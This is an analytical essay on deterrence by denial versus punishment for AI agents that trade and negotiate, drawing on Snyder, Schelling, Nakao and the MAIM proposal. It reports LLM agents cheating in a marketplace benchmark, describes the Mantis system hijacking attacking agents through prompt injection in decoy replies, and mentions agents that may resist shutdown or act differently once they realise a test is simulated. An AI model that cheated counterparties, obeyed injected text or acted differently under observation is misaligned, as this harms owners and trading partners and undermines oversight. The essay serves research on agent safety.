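# Deterrence by denial versus deterrence by punishment for AI agents

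## Deterrence and the two ways of achieving it

Deterrence means persuading another party not to attack by changing what it expects an attack to bring. Deterrence by denial makes an attack not worth trying, because it is unlikely to succeed or would gain little. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a further loss afterwards, beyond anything it loses if the attack fails. Strategists developed the two terms during the Cold War for states and armies. People who build AI agents now face the same choice, because these systems negotiate, buy, sell and otherwise act on someone's behalf, often opposite other agents that would gain by cheating them.

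Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a used phone for at most $200. A seller's agent might list a phone as "like new" when it is only in fair shape, or list a phone the seller does not have. The buyer's agent can deter such lies by denial. It asks for photographs, insists that the buyer inspect the phone in person before paying, and drops the deal if the phone does not match the listing. A seller who expects these checks has little to gain from lying.

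The agent could also deter false listings by punishment. It would warn all sellers that if they post a false listing, it will make offers on all their other goods and withdraw them at the last minute, until they have lost more in missed sales than they gained from the lie. Carrying out this threat would take the agent time and would not recover its owner's money, but the warning is meant to keep sellers from lying at all.

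Agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, already cheat in these ways. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace of 100 LLM agents for 30 days, then handed 20 of the agents to one of five models under test for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. When the instructions told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of their agreed sales that were confirmed as complete despite the item being missing or its condition overstated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week per agent, mostly through sales of things the sellers never held. Buyers could ask for photos, cancel, leave ratings and report other users. They could also inspect goods at a meeting, but there was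 no inspection step for shipped goods. Real shoppers face a similar problem. CBS News reported in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) that AI tools were accidentally steering people toward online shops that scammers had built with AI.

### Snyder's distinction and Schelling's power to hurt

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed it in a book, *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits Snyder with being the first to observe it. Snyder's main case was Western Europe. NATO could station enough conventional forces there to make Soviet conquest difficult, which is denial, or the United States could threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear strikes, which is punishment. Torsvoll points out that a country can have either capacity without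 the other. For example, it may be able to devastate an invader's homeland without being able to stop the invader's army.

Snyder also compared how denial and punishment look to an attacker. As Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, punishment threatens greater damage but is generally less likely to be carried out, because a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons may suffer the same in return. Denial through resistance on the ground is much more likely, does less damage, and is easier for the attacker to estimate in advance. Snyder did not think a perfectly sharp line separated the two, and some defences both deny and punish.

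The distinction between deterrence and defence also matters, particularly for denial. For Snyder, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces its ability to do harm. A visible lock does both, but a hidden lock only defends, since a burglar who does not know about it will still try the door. Similarly, a purchasing agent that inspects everything but gives no sign of it will catch many false listings but discourage few sellers from posting them.

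The economist Thomas Schelling approached deterrence through punishment. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he contrasted "fending off assault" with "making someone afraid to assault you". Force that fends off an assault has to match the attacker's strength, but it works regardless of what the attacker wants. Schelling remarked that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only if the victim has something to lose and understands which conduct will bring the harm on. Hurting someone gains nothing directly, so the power to do it is most useful when held in reserve.

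In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling explained that a threat must also carry an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it assures the person that they will not be shot if they stop, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Schelling used "deter" in its dictionary sense, to discourage through fear. Denial fits that definition awkwardly, because a burglar who passes over a well-locked house need not be afraid of anything. Alexander George and Richard Smoke gave a wider definition in 1974, which *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adopts. They defined deterrence as persuading an aggressor that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. This definition covers both of Snyder's methods and can be expressed arithmetically.

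### The attacker's condition

An attacker compares what it expects from attacking with what it gets by leaving things alone. An attack pays if

(1 − d)W − dL − qc > S

Here d is the chance that the defence holds, W is the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds, and L is its loss if the attack fails, such as wasted effort. The chance of being punished is q, and the size of the punishment is c. S is the payoff from not attacking, which for the seller in the phone example means selling honestly or not at all. Denial changes the first two terms by raising d or shrinking W, and anything that does either counts as hardening. Punishment changes the third term by raising q or c.

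Let a successful false listing be worth 10 to the seller and a failed one cost 2, with S at 0.

| Situation | d | q | c | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defence, no punishment | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Strong defence, no punishment | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Weak defence, likely punishment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 7.6 − 0.8 × 10 = −0.4 |

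When inspection is weak and there is no credible threat of punishment, cheating is very attractive. Better inspection would make the seller expect to lose by cheating, and so would adding a credible threat to the same weak inspection. A calculating seller therefore doesn't cheat in either of the last two rows.

The two rows differ a good deal if some seller attacks anyway, out of error or recklessness. The attack fails nine times in ten against the strong defence but succeeds eight times in ten against the weak one, and the buyer's agent must then decide whether to spend more effort hurting a seller who already has the money. As Schelling says of reprisals, this cannot undo the deed, but it can make it unprofitable and so reduce the incentive next time. But inspection uses resources on every purchase, including those from honest sellers, some of whom will not put up with it. The main attraction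 of punishment is that a threat everyone believes uses almost no resources, because the agent never has to carry it out.

All the quantities in the condition are the attacker's own estimates, which restates Snyder's point about intentions. S need not be zero. In *BazaarBench*, the $20 that agents earned under ordinary instructions is a rough stand-in for S, and the $33 they earned when told to exploit others is a rough stand-in for the left-hand side, so on average nothing in that market deterred cheating. The inequality also reflects Schelling's point about assurance. If the buyer's agent punishes honest sellers as often and as hard as dishonest ones, qc is subtracted from both sides and the threat has no effect on the seller's choice.

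An older formula, which Yamashita takes from George, uses only one probability. Deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, B is the aggressor's benefit, and C and R are the cost and damage the aggressor would suffer. The condition above reduces to George's if d equals q and S is zero. Using one probability is reasonable enough for a battle, where the troops who stop an invader also hurt it. It does not suit the phone sale, where an inspection can expose the lie without anyone retaliating, and a buyer who missed the lie can still retaliate later. Nakao's (2019) *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* also separates the two effects in its model of how a state should divide its resources, in which denial mostly raises the chance of stopping the aggression and punishment raises its cost.

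### Why AI agents face the choice

Walmart already uses LLM agents from Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In *Project Deal*, a week-long trial inside Anthropic, agents represented both the buyers and the sellers. NDTV reported that the trial took place in December 2025 with 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The goods and the money were real, and agents that ran on more capable models got better prices both when they sold and when they bought. A weaker agent can therefore cost its owner money even when nobody lies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes how an adversary can also deliberately word its messages to exploit a model's biases and extract terms that are bad for the model's owner.

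So these agents, like people, deal with others whose interests differ from their own. But an agent's developer decides, or at least influences, how it is disposed to respond. While a human buyer already has a temperament, a developer can train an agent to retaliate, train it not to, or give the matter no thought.

Training does change dispositions of this kind, as *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found in experiments on LLMs that bargain over a price. Rewarding the models for bargaining profit made them stronger negotiators but also less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they ended up bargaining aggressively rather than cooperatively, which favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained models achieved. Such side effects are a reason for caution about training an agent to punish cheats, since the agent might punish more widely than intended or become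 spiteful, valuing the other side's loss for its own sake.

LLM agents can already carry out a punishment strategy. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), a paper on uncooperative behaviour in groups of LLM agents, includes a machine-written plan for a game in which several agents share a resource. The agent announces that if anyone ever takes more than 8 units in a turn, it will take 40 units itself on every turn from then on. It keeps its own use at 8 or below for six turns and repeats the warning during them. The plan has most of what Schelling asked for: a clear limit, a stated penalty, and good behaviour as long as the others stay within the limit. But because the resource is shared, the penalty would also harm agents that had kept to the rule.

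Punishment faces a different problem when the attacker is itself an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that such agents do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. A bad reputation may not deter them either. In the condition, c may be close to zero however severe the penalty looks to a human. Schelling noticed that a driver can bluff another driver out of the way by threatening a crash, but the same threat has no effect on an unmanned vehicle. Designers could make agents care about such things, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this might backfire. An agent with a stake in its own finances may come into conflict with the person it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

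Penalties can still affect the attacking agent's owner or interfere with the agent's goal. A seller's agent that has to make sales will do worse if the platform closes its account, whether or not it minds as a person would. Denial requires less of the attacker, because it deters any agent that avoids attempts it expects to fail. Even if an agent makes those attempts anyway, most of them fail.

### Exploitability and the central question

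The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists properties of AI agents that researchers could measure to predict how interactions between agents will turn out. The list grew out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat. One of its five clusters covers strategic behaviour and includes exploitability. Under that heading, Tilli asks how hard it is for other agents to exploit a given agent, and then asks, "Does it take measures to protect itself or impose costs on exploiters?"

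That "or" joins denial and punishment. An agent could be hard to exploit because it checks every listing or because other agents have learned to fear it, and a single score for exploitability would not distinguish the two. The list has separate entries for spite, the ability to coerce others with threats, and readiness to sanction those who break norms. In principle, an agent could be very hard to exploit and score low on all three. Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, and warns that many of them overlap and depend on one another, so an agent with that profile may be hard to build.

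Tilli also separates capabilities, what an agent can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. An agent might fully understand punishment and recognise threats without tending to punish. The propensity matters here, specifically a punitive disposition, which is a settled readiness to impose losses on wrongdoers, whether to prevent later attacks or for its own sake.

An agent with no disposition to punish would add nothing to q or c itself. Courts, platforms and owners might still punish those who cheat it, but without that help, deterrence would depend on d, W and L. In the example of the false listing, with W at 10, L at 2 and S at 0, the defence would have to hold more than five times in six to make cheating unprofitable. An inspection may well be that reliable for a worn phone, but it is much less clear what an agent could inspect when another party threatens to damage its owner's business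 unless the agent pays.

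## Where denial ends and punishment begins

A buyer's agent that inspects a phone before paying is using denial, and one that makes sham offers to hurt a dishonest seller is using punishment. Many other responses are harder to classify. The agent might refuse to deal with the seller again, warn other buyers, or keep a deposit that the seller put down as a guarantee. If the seller's agent tried to break into the buyer's accounts, the buyer's agent might shut the intruder down or trick it into wasting its owner's money. A developer who wants an agent to rely on denial has to know which of these responses count as denial.

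### Why costs do not mark the line

The usual distinction is that denial lowers what an attacker expects to gain, while punishment raises what it expects to lose. Wilner and Wenger, whom Amir Lupovici quotes in *Deterrence by delivery of arms*, say that punishment works through fear of pain and denial through fear of failure.

The line is hard to draw because failure also costs the attacker something, which is why the attacker's condition includes L. In the false listing example, a successful lie is worth 10 to the seller. Suppose the buyer's checks catch six lies in ten and a failed attempt costs the seller 2. Lying is profitable, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Now suppose the seller has to send the phone to an inspection service and pay for its return if it does not match the listing, so that a failed attempt costs 8. Lying is no longer profitable, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8.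 The checks catch no more lies than before, so the added deterrence comes entirely from the higher cost of failure, yet hardly anyone would call return postage a punishment.

The formula also fails in the other direction. When a court makes a thief return the money, one could count the repayment as a smaller gain or as a penalty equal to the gain, and the total is the same.

Weapons for Ukraine are a larger example. Lupovici classes NATO members' promise to keep sending them as denial, because it was meant to show Russia that fighting on would achieve nothing. In 2022 Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, described the aim in those terms, while Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, argued that Putin would end the war only because of Russia's losses. Both were talking about the same kind of aid, which can deny and punish at once because artillery stops an army partly by destroying it.

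Snyder himself, as *Beyond deterrence* points out, recognised that denial could affect costs as well as gains.

### Means, timing and target

Lupovici (2023), in *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, accepts that denial can inflict costs, but distinguishes it from punishment by whether the defender threatens to use offensive or non-offensive means, and by whether it threatens to use them before or after the unwanted act.

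These two distinctions give four combinations. Nuclear retaliation is offensive and comes after the act, while a fortified border is non-offensive and is in place before it. Many disputed cases belong to the other two combinations. A first strike is offensive but comes before the act, and refusing to trade with an aggressor is non-offensive but comes after it.

Samuel Zilincik and Tim Sweijs, in *Beyond deterrence*, keep denial as a single category but divide it by where and when the defender interferes. They describe four logics:

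- Capability elimination removes the means of attack before the attacker can use them. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities.
- Operational paralysis keeps an attack that is under way from reaching its target, as when Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships in 2022.
- Tactical degradation weakens the attack when it arrives, which is the job of castle walls and missile defences.
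- Strategic effect reduction makes even a successful attack worthless. The Russians did this to Napoleon by ruining the land that the invaders took.

All four have counterparts in trade between agents. A marketplace can take down a scammer's fake shop, a filter can discard the scammer's messages, an inspection can expose the faulty phone, and a payment service can reverse the payment after the scammer has received it.

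Zilincik and Sweijs distinguish denial from punishment by the target. Denial frustrates the attacker's military power, whereas punishment bypasses that power and hits the population. Destroying a missile on its launcher is therefore denial, even if the launcher is expensive or the strike harms people nearby. Bombing a city to make its government give in is punishment.

Capability elimination inflicts losses on the attacker at least as much as it blocks the attack, while strategic effect reduction often only denies the attacker what it hoped to gain. Zilincik and Sweijs connect this difference with prospect theory, according to which people risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A state about to lose its weapons may therefore be more willing to fight than one that expects an attack to be useless, although they add that emotions can override this tendency.

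Denial is a very wide category that includes both Stuxnet and castle walls. *Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026) traces the confusion to two traditions that use the word differently. Writers on coercion, including Snyder and Schelling, use "denial" to mean frustrating an adversary's objectives in order to change its mind. Writers on sea power use it to mean taking away an adversary's freedom of movement, whether or not the adversary changes its mind. A payment service that reverses fraudulent payments frustrates the scammer's objective but leaves it free to try again. Closing the scammer's account restricts its movement. Naval strategists also accept denial by surprise, which defends without deterring, as a hidden lock does.

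### The no-harm test

Neither scheme depends on the defender's motive, which is often what a developer wants to know about an AI agent. A third test, which comes from neither paper, is whether the agent would still take the action if it didn't harm the attacker.

"Harm" here has to mean a loss beyond the failure of the attack and of the means of carrying it out. If a failed burglary counted as harm, even a lock would fail the test, because a lock is useless unless it stops the burglary. An inspection passes, because the buyer's agent would inspect the phone even if a lying seller lost nothing except the sale. The sham offers fail, because the agent has no reason to make them unless they cause harm. An agent that fails the test is punishing, whatever its motive, although the motive matters for training.

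The answer is mostly guesswork for a person, but a developer can test an agent. The developer can put the agent in a simulated market, tell it that insurance will compensate the dishonest seller for any lost sale, and see whether it still makes sham offers. The result would be evidence but not proof, because the agent may not believe the claim about insurance, or may behave differently if it realises that the market is simulated.

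The test only identifies punishment, so an action can pass it and still be wrong. A pickpocket passes because he would be just as happy if the victim never missed the wallet. An agent that wrecks a competitor's computers to stop one false listing also passes, if its only aim was to stop the listing.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the three tests to responses that an agent or a state might choose. Some of the entries are debatable.

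| Response | Means and timing (Lupovici) | Logic of denial (*Beyond deterrence*) | Would the agent do it without the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | Non-offensive, before the act succeeds | Tactical degradation | Yes |
| Refusing further business | Non-offensive, after | Operational paralysis of the next attempt | Yes, if it expects more cheating |
| Publishing a warning about a cheat | Non-offensive, after | Operational paralysis | Yes, if readers are at risk |
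| Seizing a deposit agreed in advance | Non-offensive, after | Strategic effect reduction, up to the victim's loss | Depends on where the money goes |
| Disabling the attacking program | Offensive if it reaches the attacker's machine; before the act succeeds | Tactical degradation or capability elimination | Yes |
| Planting a trap that damages the attacker's agent | Offensive, once the attack has begun | Tactical degradation | Only the part that stops the attack |
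| Striking first at a capability | Offensive, before | Capability elimination | Yes |

Blocking a request is denial on every test. Refusing further business already depends on the reason. An agent that expects the seller to cheat again would walk away even if the seller had plenty of other customers. If it turns down a phone that it knows to be sound and cheap, just so that the seller loses the sale, it is punishing. The two refusals look identical from outside, and Lupovici's scheme puts them in the same place, so only the no-harm test separates them. (Withdrawal of cooperation, the general name for such refusals, has its own literature.)

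A warning can harm a dishonest seller far more than a refusal can, because one post may put off hundreds of buyers. It still counts as denial if the agent would have posted it even knowing that the seller would make up the lost income honestly elsewhere. Posting an accurate account of the false listing where the seller's next customers will read it meets this test, but sending the same account to the seller's relatives does not, because they aren't potential buyers.

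The deposit is harder to classify. Suppose a seller puts down $200 and then cheats the buyer of $150. The first $150 covers the buyer's loss, and the agent would collect it just as willingly from an insurer. The other $50 is a penalty from the seller's point of view. But an agent that keeps the $50 for its owner passes the no-harm test because, like the pickpocket, it acts to get the money. If the contract requires the $50 to be destroyed, an agent that enforces that clause gains nothing and fails the test. In either case, whoever set the deposit above the likely loss probably did so to punish cheating. An arrangement can therefore deter by punishment even though the agent that carries it out has no punitive disposition, and a developer might well prefer such an arrangement.

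Whether stopping an attacking program is defensive or offensive depends largely on where the program runs. Ending a process that an intruder has started on the defender's own server is defensive. Deleting the same program from the attacker's computer is an offensive act under Lupovici's scheme, although both actions stop the program and the no-harm test treats them alike.

The tests differ most over first strikes. Zilincik and Sweijs classify the Bush administration's attack on Iraq, ostensibly meant to keep Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction, as capability elimination, which makes an invasion a form of denial. The no-harm test gives the same result if the attacker would have been satisfied had the weapons disappeared on their own. Lupovici's scheme at least separates such a strike from a fortified border. Specialists disagree here too. Zilincik notes that Derek Grossman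 and John Speed Meyers, writing about a possible war with China, seem unsure whether strikes on the Chinese mainland count as denial. Luis Simón ties denial mainly to the defender's own territory and punishment to the adversary's.

Simón's dividing line is more useful for a commercial agent. An agent that breaks into a seller's system because it expects a false listing next week may have purely protective aims, but no sensible owner would want it to break in.

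### Traps for an attacker's AI agent

Defenders can already build traps that turn an attacking agent against its owner. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that protects a computer against LLM agents that try to break in. Mantis sets up decoys, which are fake services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent exploits one, the decoy's reply contains text that the agent's model treats as instructions. This technique is called prompt injection, and it is usually used to attack AI agents.

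Mantis waits until the visitor has exploited the decoy, which serves as a check on the visitor's intentions. This check is sensible but imperfect, because an agent that a company has authorized to look for weaknesses would exploit the decoy too. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to manipulate once they had made some progress with their attack.

If the defender chooses the "passive" defence, the planted text leads the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, which keeps it away from the real system and from other targets. In the "active" defence, the text leads the agent to open its own machine to the defender, who can then gather intelligence about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to reach the rest of the attacker's network. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Current models may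 be harder to fool. Pasquini and colleagues kept all their experiments in controlled environments because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

*Beyond deterrence* classes a similar trick, a stolen file that infects the thief's computer, as tactical degradation, so by that standard all of Mantis would probably count as denial. The no-harm test gives different results for different parts of Mantis. Stalling the agent passes. But the "passive" defence also makes the agent process as much data as possible at each step to run up the attacker's bill, which a defender who only wanted to be left alone would not need to do. This is partly excusable because an attacker with a fixed budget gives up sooner when every step costs more. Taking over the attacker's machine passes only if the defender does it to end the attack and stops there.

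Pasquini and colleagues say the defender wins only if the attack fails and the sabotage also succeeds, so a defender that just kept the intruder out would not have won.

The same method works against defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that hostile web servers could hijack an AI agent designed to find security flaws, and potentially give an attacker access to the system it ran on. They then built several layers of protection against this. Attackers can protect their own agents in the same way, in which case the trap would no longer stop or hurt them.

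### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A much larger dispute about the boundary between denial and punishment concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what governments would do if a rival came close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other in response to an attack.

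In the terms used for the phone sale, the bid for dominance is the attack, and the states that would sabotage it are the defenders, even though they might fire missiles. The proposal arranges their options as a ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

Most steps on the ladder are capability elimination and pass the no-harm test. A government that corrupts a rival's training run wants the project to stop, and would be content if a power cut stopped it instead. At the top of the ladder, threatening a rival's other assets does nothing directly to its AI project. The threat works only if the loss would hurt enough to change the rival's mind, which makes it punishment. This change is harder to see in Lupovici's scheme, because every step uses offensive means and comes before superintelligence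 exists.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the same crossing point and argues that states would be driven towards it. Sabotage probably delays a project without ending it. Developers watch their models closely during training, so they may notice interference and can revert to an earlier version. Attacks on hardware have to reach machines that may differ in design and belong to several organisations, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter anyone pursuing world dominance, so the threat would have to rest on punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

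The attacker's condition supports this worry. If a state stood to gain 1,000 from success and lose 10 from failure, sabotage would have to work more than 99 times in 100 before trying stopped being worthwhile. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, made a related objection. A state that halts its programme voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

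MIRI also found a circularity in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when a rival has crossed the line that justifies sabotage. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something easier to find, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, which again leads to punishment.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, because states disrupt a project they see as an imminent threat and are not responding to an attack. They added that the victim doesn't need to be able to tell who did it, because the risk of sabotage deters either way.

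They also disputed that sabotage would be weak. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival that pressed on anyway would have to divert resources from research to protection. It would also confirm its hostile intentions, after which other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". To the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, they replied that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence.

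The reply answers the point about attribution well, since attribution matters a great deal for punishment and much less for denial. It is less convincing against MIRI. A project can become slower and more expensive without failing, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM partly by arguing that it would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. Their account of preemption also fits only the part of the escalation ladder that targets AI projects. It does not explain how a threat to unrelated assets would be anything other than punishment, and the phrase "sober next steps" could cover such threats.

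MAIM is also odd for a scheme based on denial because it requires each side to remain vulnerable. A state can stop a rival's AI project through sabotage only if the rival can't block the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly favourable to deterrence, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

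Other proposals are more clearly either denial or punishment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which comes closest to strategic effect reduction and involves no attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise rejects what it describes as threats of preventive war and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Manheim (2026), by contrast, in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that any state or developer that breaks an AI treaty will face a penalty larger than its gain. This penalty is openly punitive, since its size depends on the gain and not on what it would take to stop the project.

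Striking first has also been raised as a practical option. In September, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a former national security official wants the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres and to begin preparing drills.

### What a rule of "denial only" would permit

A developer who wants an agent to use only denial cannot rely on the no-harm test alone, because it would let the agent sabotage a competitor for protective reasons. The rule must also limit the means the agent can use. A workable rule might let the agent take a defensive measure if it would do so even if the measure did the attacker no harm, and if the measure stays within the owner's systems and property, the agent's freedom to choose whether to deal, and terms the other side has accepted.

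Such a rule would still allow the agent many responses. It could inspect goods, block requests, expel intruders from its owner's servers, keep backups, reverse payments where the contract allows, and leave a partner who cheats. It could refuse to pay an extortionist and give an accurate warning to people who might be the next victims. It could stall an intruder with a decoy, as long as it did not set out to drain the intruder's resources. It could also collect a deposit to cover its owner's loss, but the people who write the contracts would decide on any larger forfeits.

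The agent could not take over an attacker's machine, even to end an attack, or strike at a capability that someone might use against it later. It could not make sham offers, spread a warning to people with no use for it, or damage anything unrelated to the attack. Some of what the rule forbids would be effective and cheap for the defender, such as running up the bill of an attacking agent that is already inside a decoy.

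The rule would also have to cover threats. An agent that threatened to make sham offers would still be practising deterrence by punishment, even if it never made any. Truthfully telling a seller that the marketplace closes the accounts of people who post false listings is different, because the agent is reporting a penalty that the marketplace decides whether to impose.

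## How much each method deters: the attacker's calculation

How much an agent loses by giving up punishment depends on how much each method deters for the same effort. Nakao models this for a state's military budget. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to a buyer's agent that can spend its time either checking goods or punishing cheats.

### Nakao's model

The defender splits a budget Q between denial, D, and punishment, P. The attacker sees the split and then decides whether to attack. In Nakao's worked example the attacker has a military strength of 2, and the chance that the defence holds is

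d = D³ / (D³ + 8)

The 8 is the attacker's strength cubed, so a defender who spends 2 on denial has an even chance. The attacker gains 5 if it wins and loses 5 if it fails. Each unit of punishment costs it a further 2 either way. Attacking is therefore worth

5(1 − d) − 5d − 2P

This is the left-hand side of the attacker's condition, with W and L both at 5 and punishment certain to arrive.

The attacker compares this value with S, its payoff from not attacking. The defender doesn't know S and treats every value from −5 to 5 as equally likely. If attacking is worth 3, for example, the attacker holds back only if S is between 3 and 5, so the chance of peace is 2 in 10. In general, the chance of peace is d + 0.2P, up to a maximum of 1. It is Q³/(Q³ + 8) if the defender spends everything on denial, and 0.2Q, up to the same maximum, if the defender spends everything on punishment.

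| Budget Q | Chance of peace, denial alone | Chance of peace, punishment alone | Chance of peace, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 (all punishment) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 (all denial) |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.97 (2.86 denial, 1.14 punishment) |

A small amount of denial has almost no effect. The first half-unit raises the chance of peace by less than 2 percentage points, because a small force facing a much larger one nearly always loses. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 units adds 20 points, but going from 4 to 4.5 adds only 3, since by then the attacker already expects to lose. Each half-unit of punishment adds 10 points, whatever the starting level. Nakao justifies this by noting that even very weak parties, such as individual terrorists, can do great damage to civilians.

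The best choice therefore changes twice as the budget grows. Punishment alone is best below 1.51, and denial alone is best from 1.51 to 2.86. Above 2.86, the defender should keep denial at 2.86 and spend the rest on punishment. Nakao suggests North Korea as an example of a weak defender that relies on punishment; Germany, Italy and Japan as middling ones that rely on denial; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as strong ones that use both. These examples illustrate the model but hardly test it. Germany and Japan also have American nuclear protection, and Nakao warns that his model leaves out allies and other third parties.

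A defender also cares about what happens when deterrence fails. With a budget of 1, denial alone leaves an 89% chance of an attack but stops one attack in nine, so the attacker succeeds 79% of the time. Punishment alone leaves an 80% chance of an attack and stops none, so the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. With a budget of 2, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time under denial and 60% under punishment. In an appendix, Nakao lets the defender care about how a war ends as well as whether it starts, and denial then overtakes punishment at a budget of 0.98.

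### When punishment is unreliable

The model assumes that every punishment is carried out. A real agent may not know who cheated it, or may decide that retaliating isn't worth it. Nakao does not work out this case, but his example is easy to extend to it. If punishment is carried out only half the time, each unit adds 0.1 to the chance of peace. The thresholds move to about 0.94 and 3.65, so denial alone is best when the defender has between roughly half and nearly twice the attacker's strength.

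Unreliable punishment also helps a strong defender very little. With a budget of 4, adding reliable punishment raised the chance of peace by 8 percentage points, from 0.89 to 0.97. If punishment succeeds only half the time, the best split of the budget between denial and punishment raises the chance of peace by half a percentage point over denial alone. An agent that can check goods thoroughly therefore loses almost nothing by giving up a threat it would often fail to carry out.

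Having two attackers can have the same effect. Suppose two sellers cheat an agent in the same week and it has time to retaliate against only one. If neither knows which it will be, each faces half the expected punishment. A filter that recognises a particular fraud, on the other hand, works on both sellers at little extra cost. (Inspections in person don't have this advantage, because the buyer has to pay for each one.)

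More severe punishment has the opposite effect. If each unit of punishment reduced the attacker's payoff by more than about 2.65 instead of 2, punishment alone would beat denial alone at every budget. This is consistent with Nakao's general result, in which denial is never the better choice if punishment is severe enough. Nuclear retaliation may well be that severe. A shopping agent has no comparable threat to make against a seller, and few owners would want it to have one.

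### Which agents can rely on denial

By Nakao's numbers, relying on denial suits agents of middling strength best. A weak agent can't check well enough to deter anyone, while a strong one already checks so well that more checking is wasted. Punishment doesn't make the weak agent safe either. Even at the top of the range where punishment is the best choice, the chance of peace is only 30%. A weak agent would be better off on a marketplace that does the checking for it.

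This conclusion assumes that denial needs a minimum scale to work, which may not be true in commerce. A tenth of an adequate army is close to useless in a war, but asking for one photograph in a phone sale takes little effort and might expose a large share of false listings. If the chance that the defence holds were D/(D + 2), with no cubes, the first units of denial would be the most valuable. A budget of 1 would then give a 33% chance of peace through denial and still only 20% through punishment. Even weak agents should then start with denial, and punishment would be worth adding only above a budget of about 1.16.

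The assumption that attackers lose a lot when they fail matters more. Nakao reasonably makes L as large as W, because losing a war is a disaster. But a scammer's program that fails to fool a buyer loses perhaps a few seconds. If L is zero and everything else stays the same, even a perfect defence deters only half of attackers, because anyone whose S is below zero has nothing to lose by trying. Punishment alone then deters more attackers than denial alone at every budget. If punishment also lands only half the time, the two changes cancel out and the original thresholds return. A designer who wants denial to deter should therefore make attacks fail and also make attackers lose something when they do, such as the return postage in the phone sale.

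Nakao's attacker also attacks only once, but *Denial and punishment in war* (Nakao, 2022) models a war as a series of battles in which each side chooses whether to hit the other's forces (denial) or its civilians (punishment). Denial largely determines who wins, while punishment can affect how long the war lasts. In some cases the side that wins an early battle then turns to punishment, and the loser gives in. Punishment is more useful here than in the single-attack model, but in those cases it works only after denial has given one side the advantage.

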